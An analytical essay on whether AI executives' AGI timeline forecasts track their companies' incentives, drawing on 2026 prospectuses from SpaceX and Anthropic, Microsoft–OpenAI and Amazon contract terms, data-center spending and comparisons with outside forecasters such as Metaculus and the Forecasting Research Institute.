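Amodei was already making bold predictions before Anthropic took the lead. Kahn reports that at Davos in January, he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. He has also given a 90% chance that AI will match human cognition within ten years, with a "hunch" that it could take only one or two, according to Frontier Voices. His first clear forecast after Anthropic took the lead was the September warning about a swarm of AI agents. He gave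 it six to twelve months, a period that ends between March and September 2027, near the start of the window he had been giving for powerful AI since January 2025.

He didn't push his AGI dates back once Anthropic was ahead, so catching up can't have been his main reason for predicting AGI soon. He did add a call for a slowdown, but that summer's attack on Hugging Face would have given him a reason to do so whatever Anthropic's market position.

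### Why few of the cases are clean

The table compares each change with what the incentive explanation predicts.

| Change | Predicted date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: Google buys DeepMind, 2014 | Later | Still 2028 | Counterexample |
| Suleyman: Google to Inflection, 2022 | Nearer | AGI still distant, no year | Weak counterexample |
| Suleyman: Inflection to Microsoft, 2024 | Later, or none | A range of up to ten years | Counterexample |
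| Suleyman: Microsoft renegotiates with OpenAI, 2025 | Nearer | New goal within weeks, nearer dates only in February | Support on goals, unclear on dates |
| LeCun: Meta to AMI Labs, 2025 | Nearer | No year before or after | Counterexample |
| Meta: new laboratory, fewer open weights, from 2025 | Nearer | Bolder language, no year | Weak support on tone |
| xAI: merger, listing and lease, 2026 | Unclear | Still five years away | Uninformative |
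| Anthropic: most valuable laboratory, 2026 | No change from dependence | Little change | Uninformative |

Four of the eight cases count somewhat against the incentive explanation, but they involve only three people, all scientists or founders with strong opinions. Executives who care less about the technology might be more willing to adjust their forecasts to suit an employer, and they are less likely to leave a record of dated predictions.

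Technical progress makes several of the comparisons unreliable. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, between Suleyman's last forecast at Inflection and his first detailed one at Microsoft. If the new job had pushed his forecast a year or two later and the new model had pulled it three years earlier, the net shift would have been earlier, hiding the effect of the job. His forecasts at Google and Inflection are seven years apart, and ChatGPT was released and became popular between them.

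People also choose their moves, often because of what they believe. LeCun left Meta partly over the disagreement reflected in his forecasts, so his departure can't show how a random change of employer would have affected those forecasts. Musk controlled both companies in the xAI merger. DeepMind's founders agreed to sell, and might have refused if they had expected AGI within two years. When a belief causes the move, an unchanged forecast is to be expected, even if employers do influence people who don't choose their moves.

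The change in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the closest to an exception, because it came from a negotiation between the companies rather than from Suleyman's own forecasts. It is also the only change after which a leader clearly talked differently, although he first changed his goal rather than his date.

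## Securities filings, contracts and spending

Mustafa Suleyman changed his goal within weeks of Microsoft renegotiating its contract with OpenAI, so legal documents can affect how executives talk about AGI. Legal documents and spending can also help outsiders judge whether executives mean what they say. A leader who gives a wrong AGI date on a podcast loses some credibility, but a company that misleads people in a prospectus may have to compensate them, and one that builds too many data centers still has to pay for them. If leaders distort their dates in interviews, those dates should become later or vaguer where a mistake has worse consequences.

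### How US law treats forecasts

US law is fairly lenient toward forecasts, so fear of lawsuits may not explain why listed companies avoid giving AGI dates. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor, a rule that protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong. A company can qualify by labeling a statement as a forecast and adding specific warnings about what could make it fail. Even without the warnings, shareholders have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. If Satya Nadella told investors that he expected AGI by 2030 and it didn't arrive, they would find it hard to sue him successfully.

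The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings. A company going public is liable for important misstatements in its registration statement, the document it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), even if nobody meant to deceive. Courts may still decide that clear warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone. In 2015 the Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it leaves out facts that undercut its opinion.

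The legal risk of naming an AGI date should therefore peak around an IPO and fall afterward. Microsoft listed in 1986 and Amazon in 1997, so fear of lawsuits poorly explains why Nadella and Andy Jassy don't name a date. Jassy has forecast Amazon's cloud sales ten years ahead, and Demis Hassabis names AGI dates freely although he works for a listed company. Lawyers may still advise more caution than the law requires, because even a lawsuit that fails is expensive to defend.

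The safe harbor covers only statements about the future, so it can protect "AGI will arrive in 2028" but not "AGI has arrived." Jensen Huang and Elon Musk therefore made the riskier kind of statement when they announced that AGI and superintelligence were here. They were probably still safe, because neither man defined his term and courts usually dismiss claims over statements too vague for an investor to rely on. A loose definition reduces both the legal and the reputational risk of being wrong.

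### SpaceX gives dates for satellites

On June 1, 2026, eleven days before its shares began trading, SpaceX filed a revised prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its glossary does not define AGI or superintelligence, although it defines a "lunar mass driver", which would launch cargo from the Moon without rockets, and a "Kardashev Type II" civilization, which uses all the energy of its star. SpaceX defines a frontier model as a "leading-edge, sophisticated large language model, such as Grok", so Grok counts as one regardless of how it ranks against other models.

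The entry closest to AGI is Macrohard, a platform that SpaceX is developing to "create a fully AI-operated software company". An AI that could run an entire software company would have much of the digital ability that Musk forecast on social media for the end of 2027, but SpaceX gave no date when it defined Macrohard for investors.

SpaceX did give dates for hardware, even though the safe harbor didn't protect them. It expected its Starship rocket to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, a new generation of mobile satellites to follow in 2027, and satellites carrying AI processors to go up "as early as 2028". This suggests the company wasn't avoiding forecasts in general. Engineers can divide a satellite program into steps and estimate how long each will take, but Musk has never publicly explained which steps lead from Grok to AGI. It would be odd for the glossary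 to omit such a plan if he had one, and without one, his dates are better read as his own guesses than as the company's forecasts.

SpaceX told investors that its businesses could sell into markets worth an estimated $28.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). AI accounted for 93% of that total, mostly in applications for businesses. If the estimate refers to annual spending, as such estimates usually do, the AI part is more than a fifth of annual world output. AI would have to do much of the work people now do in offices before customers spent that much on it. The estimate therefore comes close to assuming AGI, but it includes no arrival date that could prove wrong. This resembles the deep hype that Belsunces Gonçalves describes. SpaceX warned that its market estimates might be inaccurate.

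SpaceX's prospectus shows how much the company was already risking on AI. In 2025 the AI segment earned $3.2 billion in revenue, lost $6.36 billion from operations and received $12.7 billion of capital spending, about 61% of the company's total. In the first quarter of 2026 the segment's share of capital spending rose to 76%, and the amount was more than nine times its revenue. Axios observed that the offering depended much more on expected growth and investors' deference to Musk than on the existing business. SpaceX had a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 and hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion.

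A prospectus can also mislead by omission. SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, wrote to the SEC four days after SpaceX's listing to complain that the company hadn't mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger in February (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). An investor judging whether xAI could build AGI by any date would want to know about those departures.

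The timing of Musk's forecasts fits the legal argument reasonably well, but habit explains it at least as well. The contrast between his forecasts and his own company's prospectus is more informative.

### Anthropic rewrites a paragraph

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. In passages quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company predicts that abundant AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater effect than industrialization or electricity. "Rapidly" is the only indication of timing in those passages. In January, by contrast, Dario Amodei had written that AI might be one to two years from building its own successors.

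Amodei is also more precise about danger when he speaks for himself. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the prospectus, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but gives no probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company plays down the danger to sound as normal as possible.

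That may be right about the tone, but risk factors are poor evidence, in either direction, of what a company believes. A warning is easy to add and can help defeat a later lawsuit, so lawyers include nearly everything they can think of. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that so many words contain little about the risks to everyone else. It is more revealing that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among its business risks, which suggests that a badly wrong public forecast would do the company some harm. In the shading model, that means Amodei's c is well above zero.

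Anthropic came closest to stating a timeline in a paragraph that it revised twice before the sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the versions. On October 26 the company warned that it might recognize a large acceleration in its own research only afterward. On November 2 it said that this had already happened, and added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, nine days before trading began, it told investors that it had met the threshold.

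The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This is much easier to achieve than AGI. Under the policy, a model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem close to doing so.

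The announcement still affects any AGI forecast based on the earlier pace. If a system was four years away at the old rate of progress, it would be two years away at double that rate, and closer if progress kept accelerating. A forecaster who had already allowed for the speed-up would have no reason to change the date. Anthropic therefore gave investors a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but did not give a date.

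The strength of the evidence is hard to judge. Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models, but it didn't identify them or predict how much they would speed up its research. In August it had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought it probably hadn't. Outsiders can't repeat the later assessment because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts for future models.

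It is also unclear whether the change was disclosure or promotion. Skeptics point out that a prospectus serves both purposes, as IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) acknowledges in its account of the November 2 version. But buyers can sue over an important omission as well as a false statement, so a company that expected to cross the threshold had a strong legal reason to disclose it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that mainly wanted to excite investors would probably have publicized the change more widely, although reporters were reading every amendment closely that month.

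Anthropic was more open about its dependence on AI progress in its prospectus than its leader, Amodei, usually is in public. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. He also finds that the company won't slow frontier development on its own. It will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but it wants the rest of Amodei's September proposal to apply to the whole industry. This gave investors less reason to worry that Amodei's call for restraint would cost them money. His warning looks less like a sacrifice than it did in September, though it may still be sincere, since a slowdown by one company might only let another take the lead.

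According to IT之家, Anthropic also wrote that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. "Closing the loop", as the company has promised it to investors, would therefore still involve people.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had money as well as reputation at stake in the definition of AGI. When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019, its license covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI thus had a financial reason to declare AGI early, because a declaration would exclude its most valuable systems from Microsoft's license. For the same reason, Microsoft wanted a late declaration, or a definition so demanding that OpenAI would never meet it.

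The two companies later agreed on a definition that favored Microsoft. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum that its early investors could receive. OpenAI was then losing billions of dollars a year. A system that outperformed people at most paid work would have met the definition in OpenAI's charter, but not necessarily the one in the contract. A narrow but extremely popular product might also earn $100 billion without coming close to general intelligence.

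This clause was in force in early 2025, when Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and Nadella dismissed companies' own AGI milestones. The contract gave each man a reason to say what he did, which fits the incentive explanation well. But each had other reasons too, and Nadella's skepticism about software that hasn't yet changed the economy was consistent with his views on slow adoption.

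In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, a decision that had previously belonged to OpenAI's board alone. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to them. But it would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft after verification.

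The revenue share gives a rough idea of what an early verdict was worth. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which had reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. At that rate, verification one year earlier would have saved OpenAI about $4 billion. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have indirectly recovered up to $1.1 billion of that as a shareholder, leaving it about $2.9 billion worse off. The saving depended on the expert panel's verdict, so Altman could gain from optimistic talk in interviews only if it influenced the panel.

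The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. Greg Brockman could therefore tell reporters in September that the term AGI no longer had any contractual effect.

The timing fits poorly with a simple incentive explanation. Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era five months after OpenAI had given up the money that a verified declaration could have brought. If the revenue share had been his main motive, he would have spoken earlier. But the new terms also removed a risk. Under the old ones, claiming AGI could have led to a dispute with OpenAI's most important supplier and an embarrassing verdict from the panel. In the shading model, both g and c fell, and the remark became closer to cheap talk.

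Nadella no longer needs AGI to be declared late to protect Microsoft's revenue, but he still gave no AGI date in his June 2026 remarks. The contract may have made his language sharper in 2025, but it can't be the main reason he avoids forecasts.

### Amazon's conditional billions

Amazon may have given OpenAI a new reason to declare AGI. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion, $15 billion of it at once and the other $35 billion after OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information reported that the conditions could include a stock market listing or the achievement of AGI. If meeting either one was enough, OpenAI ruled out the first for 2026 when it postponed its listing until 2027.

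On that reading, OpenAI had $35 billion to gain from declaring AGI in September 2026, while it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Its leaders' statements don't fit that incentive well. Brockman presented AGI's arrival as his personal belief and declined to make a formal declaration, though a company trying to satisfy a contract would want one. He also said that nothing in a contract depended on AGI, which conflicts with the report. The terms may have changed, the report may have been wrong, or he may have been thinking only of Microsoft.

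Amazon's interest is less obvious than Microsoft's was, because Amazon would be buying shares, whereas Microsoft stood to lose a license. If Amazon could buy the shares at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, it would want the conditions met quickly, because shares costing $35 billion would be worth about $57 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in September. If it had to pay the current price, it would gain by waiting for better evidence that OpenAI's technology worked. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has published enough of the terms to show which price applies.

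The table sets out who would gain from the timing of a declaration under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI gains from an early declaration | What its partner gains from a late one |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from 2019 | Keeps AGI outside Microsoft's license | Keeps access to the newest technology |
| Microsoft, October 2025 to April 2026 | Stops sharing revenue and research methods, if the panel agrees | Keeps both for longer |
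| Microsoft, since April 2026 | Nothing under the contract | Nothing under the contract |
| Amazon, reported terms of February 2026 | Could receive $35 billion | Depends on the share price it agreed to |

### What data centers reveal

Companies that say little about AGI are spending as if they expect major advances in AI. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in the previous quarter. Most of this money was for data centers and their chips. Someone who distrusts interviews could argue that these budgets show what Jassy and Nadella expect, since no board would approve such sums for a small improvement in chatbots.

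The reply is that data centers can make money without AGI. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a data center costs 100, earns 80 over the life of its chips if AGI doesn't arrive, and earns 300 if it does. Building it pays on average when the probability p satisfies

300p + 80(1 − p) > 100

which means a p above about 9%. If the data center would earn 110 without AGI, building it pays even when p is zero. An outsider who sees only the building can't tell a company that is nearly certain of AGI from one that considers it very unlikely. To draw a conclusion about AGI, the outsider also has to know what the company expects to earn from ordinary AI.

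Amazon's figures suggest that it expects demand for ordinary AI to grow substantially. To recover $200 billion over six years with a 10% annual return, it would need about $46 billion a year in cash after running costs. Jassy reported $15 billion in annualized revenue for its AI services. This comparison overstates the gap because some of the spending is for warehouses and other cloud services, but the investment still depends on demand growing several times over.

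Rapid growth in demand could justify a great deal of construction, even to an executive with no opinion about AGI. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus, gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was earning at almost 15 times that rate from models that, by its own account, couldn't replace its researchers.

Much of the demand also comes from companies that do expect AGI. According to Huxiu, Anthropic has computing agreements worth about $269.4 billion in all ($114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft). In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Jassy can therefore build data centers for Anthropic without sharing Amodei's forecast. Amazon takes on some of the risk, because it would still own the data centers if Anthropic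 couldn't pay.

Anthropic's side of these agreements is stronger evidence that it expects AI to keep improving. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $895.4 billion as of early November, more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company that expected AI to stop improving soon would be reckless to sign such contracts.

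The contracts are a much weaker signal of belief in AGI, because a leader could sign them expecting very good software but not AGI. If the commitments fell evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. It spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu. To keep that share unchanged, it would need about $187 billion of revenue a year, or 2.75 times its third-quarter rate. That is a demanding target, but revenue grew by about 47% in that quarter alone, and three more quarters of such growth would be enough.

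Spending on AI chips is limited evidence of when a company expects AGI, because the chips become outdated within several years. A company that buys them in 2026 is relying mainly on demand up to about 2032. The purchase is equally consistent with expecting AGI in 2028 or in 2045, provided that customers want the chips in the meantime. Companies may also build as insurance, as Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was doing. To do that, he needs only to think that the most optimistic forecasts might be right.

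### Do the biggest spenders make the boldest claims?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), counts capital spending among the inputs with real predictive value because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also note that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. If leaders' public claims reflected how much their firms invest, the largest investors would announce the earliest AGI dates.

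The table tests this for five companies. For Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, it compares the spending plans they announced in early 2026 with their 2025 revenue. They have since raised some of those plans. Microsoft's ratio uses figures for the last quarter of 2025, and SpaceX's uses figures for the full year.

| Company | Capital spending | Share of revenue | Leader's nearest AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|
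| Amazon | About $200 billion in 2026 | 28% | None |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 | 45% | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Microsoft | $37.5 billion in one quarter | 46% | None |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026 | 62% | None |
| SpaceX | $20.7 billion in 2025 | 111% | End of 2027 |

In dollars, the pattern is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if firms that spend more announced earlier AGI dates. Amazon plans to spend the most and its leader names no date, while SpaceX spent by far the least and Musk names the nearest one. Anthropic doesn't fit either. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised about $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, so Amodei made his boldest forecasts when it had spent very little of its capital.

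Spending as a share of revenue matches the dates somewhat better, because SpaceX moves to the top and Amazon to the bottom. However, Meta comes second without having named a year, and Alphabet, whose laboratory leader has named one, spends about the same share as Microsoft. The measure also overlaps heavily with dependence, since a company with small revenue and large AI plans will have a high ratio almost by definition. A match between the ratio and the dates would therefore mostly repeat what was already known about challengers.

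The term "skin in the game" can also mislead when forecasters are spending other people's money. Amazon funds most of its data centers from its own profits, so its shareholders lose directly if demand disappoints. Anthropic relies heavily on new investment and future revenue to meet its commitments. Its founders would lose a fortune on paper if AI stalled, but their company would not be worth nearly as much without the forecasts that attracted the capital.

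The review gives another reason not to infer a forecast from a budget. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Google's executives, for example, disagree by years while sharing one capital plan. A company's leaders can agree on a budget for different reasons.

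## Outside forecasts and dates that have passed

Budgets and contracts reveal little about when leaders expect AGI, so we can also compare their dates with forecasts by people who have less to gain. If outsiders with no shares to sell expect AGI at about the same time as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, self-interested shading of dates can explain less of the gap between those two men and everyone else. The dates in some of the companies' own forecasts have also passed, so we can check whether those forecasts were accurate, though not whether the companies believed them.

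### When outsiders expect AGI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who give the Forecasting Research Institute monthly forecasts. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and members of the public answer the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for AGI under a demanding definition. A commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047.

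The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which makes the forecast look earlier than it is. With an 80% chance of arrival this century, and a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if that happens, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. It would reach 50% around 2057, though multiplying medians gives only a rough answer. The question also asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, so anyone who expects experts to be slow to agree should name a later year.

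Musk forecasts that AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Of the companies' forecasts, this is the closest match to the panel's definition. It requires at least as much ability, though it sets no limit on cost. The experts' date is more than 20 years later, and a stricter definition can't explain the difference.

Forecasts from outside the firms depend heavily on the definition used. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same researchers gave a date 69 years later, 2116, when asked about the full automation of labor.

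On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030 as of July 2026. The question includes a robotics test, so its criteria are stricter than most companies' definitions. The median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027.

The Metaculus date stood at April 2030 in February 2025, according to a saved copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and at April 2033 a year later, according to Longterm Wiki. By July 2026 it was back in 2030. The middle of Demis Hassabis's range moved in almost the same way, from 2029 to 2033 and back to 2030 by May 2026. His employer's finances can't have moved a crowd of about 1,800 forecasters, so he and the forecasters were probably reacting to the same evidence, or else they were listening to him. Amodei's window didn't move later during 2025, when the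 crowd's date and Hassabis's both did.

The boldest outside forecasters are the AI Futures Project, a small group known for the *AI 2027* scenario. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

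In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a slower transition, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast | Closest company date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Musk: end of 2027 |
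| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | November 2030 | Hassabis: late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Probably 2027 | OpenAI: March 2028, for an easier goal |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | Amodei: early 2027 to early 2028 |
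| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None |

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is a system that works alongside its staff. The AI Futures Project, which has no product to sell, expects AI that could replace the staff in 2027. Even if OpenAI is announcing an earlier date than it believes, its date is still later than this outside forecast, and for a system that is easier to build.

### Whether outsiders are independent

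Forecasters who depend on a company's information can repeat its errors. The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because of a report on Anthropic by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on a combined set of tests at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

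Together these figures imply that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7, the number the AI Futures Project used. But when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 the same calculation gives 1.08, which would hardly justify a new forecast. METR also concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence.

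Two of the project's other methods extend trends in Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated and in workers' reports of how much AI helps them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a company that was nine days from selling shares. METR's access makes the evidence better than a chief executive's word, but the forecast still isn't independent of Anthropic.

Some outsiders trust the companies more directly. In the project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecasters treated company researchers' claims as some evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people should have believed Anthropic and OpenAI about their internal pace months before METR confirmed it, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

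The project's members also have their own reasons to sound urgent, because they want companies to pause development. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, so the agreement between his dates and those of Musk, Altman and Amodei could reflect a shared background as well as shared evidence.

Subject to those doubts, the comparison limits how much shading could explain. The middle of Amodei's window is about mid-2027. The project's estimate gives even odds of a similar level of AI by about the end of 2027, roughly half a year later. The expert panel's date is more than 20 years later than Amodei's. The possible amount of shading therefore depends on which outsiders deserve more trust.

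### An older gap between researchers

Long before AGI was a large business, people working on it expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, analyzes public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gathered. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap ranged from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least 60 between the least optimistic.

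In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) adds that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. She considers three explanations. People may underestimate how long their own projects will take, AGI researchers may know something that others don't, or optimists may be more likely to enter the field. She thinks this last effect must explain some of the gap, because it would arise even if everyone were reasonable and equally well informed. But all three explanations would produce similar distributions of dates, so the data can't show how much each contributes.

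The sample has weaknesses. A colleague sorted people into groups quickly, using his own knowledge and some web searches, and probably already knew some of their predictions. The predictions span at least 12 years, and everyone in the sample chose to predict publicly, which people with short timelines do more often. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* therefore treats the roughly two-decade gap as the most that selection is likely to explain.

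This is still useful evidence about today's companies. Most of these researchers had no billion-dollar funding round to protect, yet they differed from their colleagues in the same direction that the incentive explanation predicts for founders. The 18-year difference is nearly as large as the gap between Musk and the expert panel, so selection could produce most of the gap between Musk and the panel without anyone misstating a date. However, researchers who want grants or attention have incentives too.

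Working in the AI industry doesn't seem to lead people to announce early AGI dates the way working on AGI does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic difference between the forecasts of the panel's industry experts and those of its other experts. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so even if those 20 expected AGI 15 years earlier than everyone else, the industry average would be only four years earlier. Those 20 also weren't speaking for their companies.

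The same announcement reports that the median expert expected much less progress than company leaders did. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that even the slowest of the three scenarios offered for 2030 in one question describes AI close to AGI. Skeptical experts had no scenario that matched their views, so the true gap with company leaders may be wider. The institute also corrected its description of the results after another complaint, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

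### The outsiders' own record

Outside forecasters with late AGI dates have recently underestimated how fast AI is improving. In a spring 2026 survey, experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

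In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward, though formally validating the result could take several years.

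Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though Todd thinks they were only slightly so. He suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, Amodei's "two to three years" from January 2025 would mean two to nine years, or 2027 to 2034. That is a large extrapolation, because a company can see six months ahead in its own research but not nine years.

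Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a reason to conclude that doubters' forecasts were poor. But he also reports his own errors, which mostly underestimated the pace of progress. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

People who expect AGI soon can still make careful short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey in which half the participants expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were still close to the results on most tests related to AI research. The AI Futures Project predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first calculated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast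 as in their scenario, and later raised this to 75%.

This evidence weakens the case for treating the panel's 2050 as the honest date and everything earlier as exaggeration, but it doesn't settle when AGI will arrive. Cautious forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and a forecaster who underestimated test scores may still be right that some harder obstacle remains.

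### Company claims that have fallen due

The table scores claims as of December 2026. A claim is "right" if its plain meaning came true on time, "late" if it came true afterward, and "wrong" if it still hasn't. It is "too vague" if reasonable readers could disagree about whether it came true.

| Claim | Due | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Wrong if it means every cognitive skill |
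| Amodei: AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Late at Anthropic; unproven for all code |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Altman: systems that find novel insights | End of 2026 | Right |
| OpenAI: an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Zuckerberg: AI doing half the development on one project | April 2026 | Too vague |
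| Tang: a new paradigm for AI | End of 2026 | Too vague |

Musk's claim is the clearest miss, although he said "probably". Weeks after the deadline, Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that its best model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, so some people could still do intellectual work that AI couldn't. Musk never said what he meant by "smarter". If he only meant better at hard mathematics, AI may since have passed everyone.

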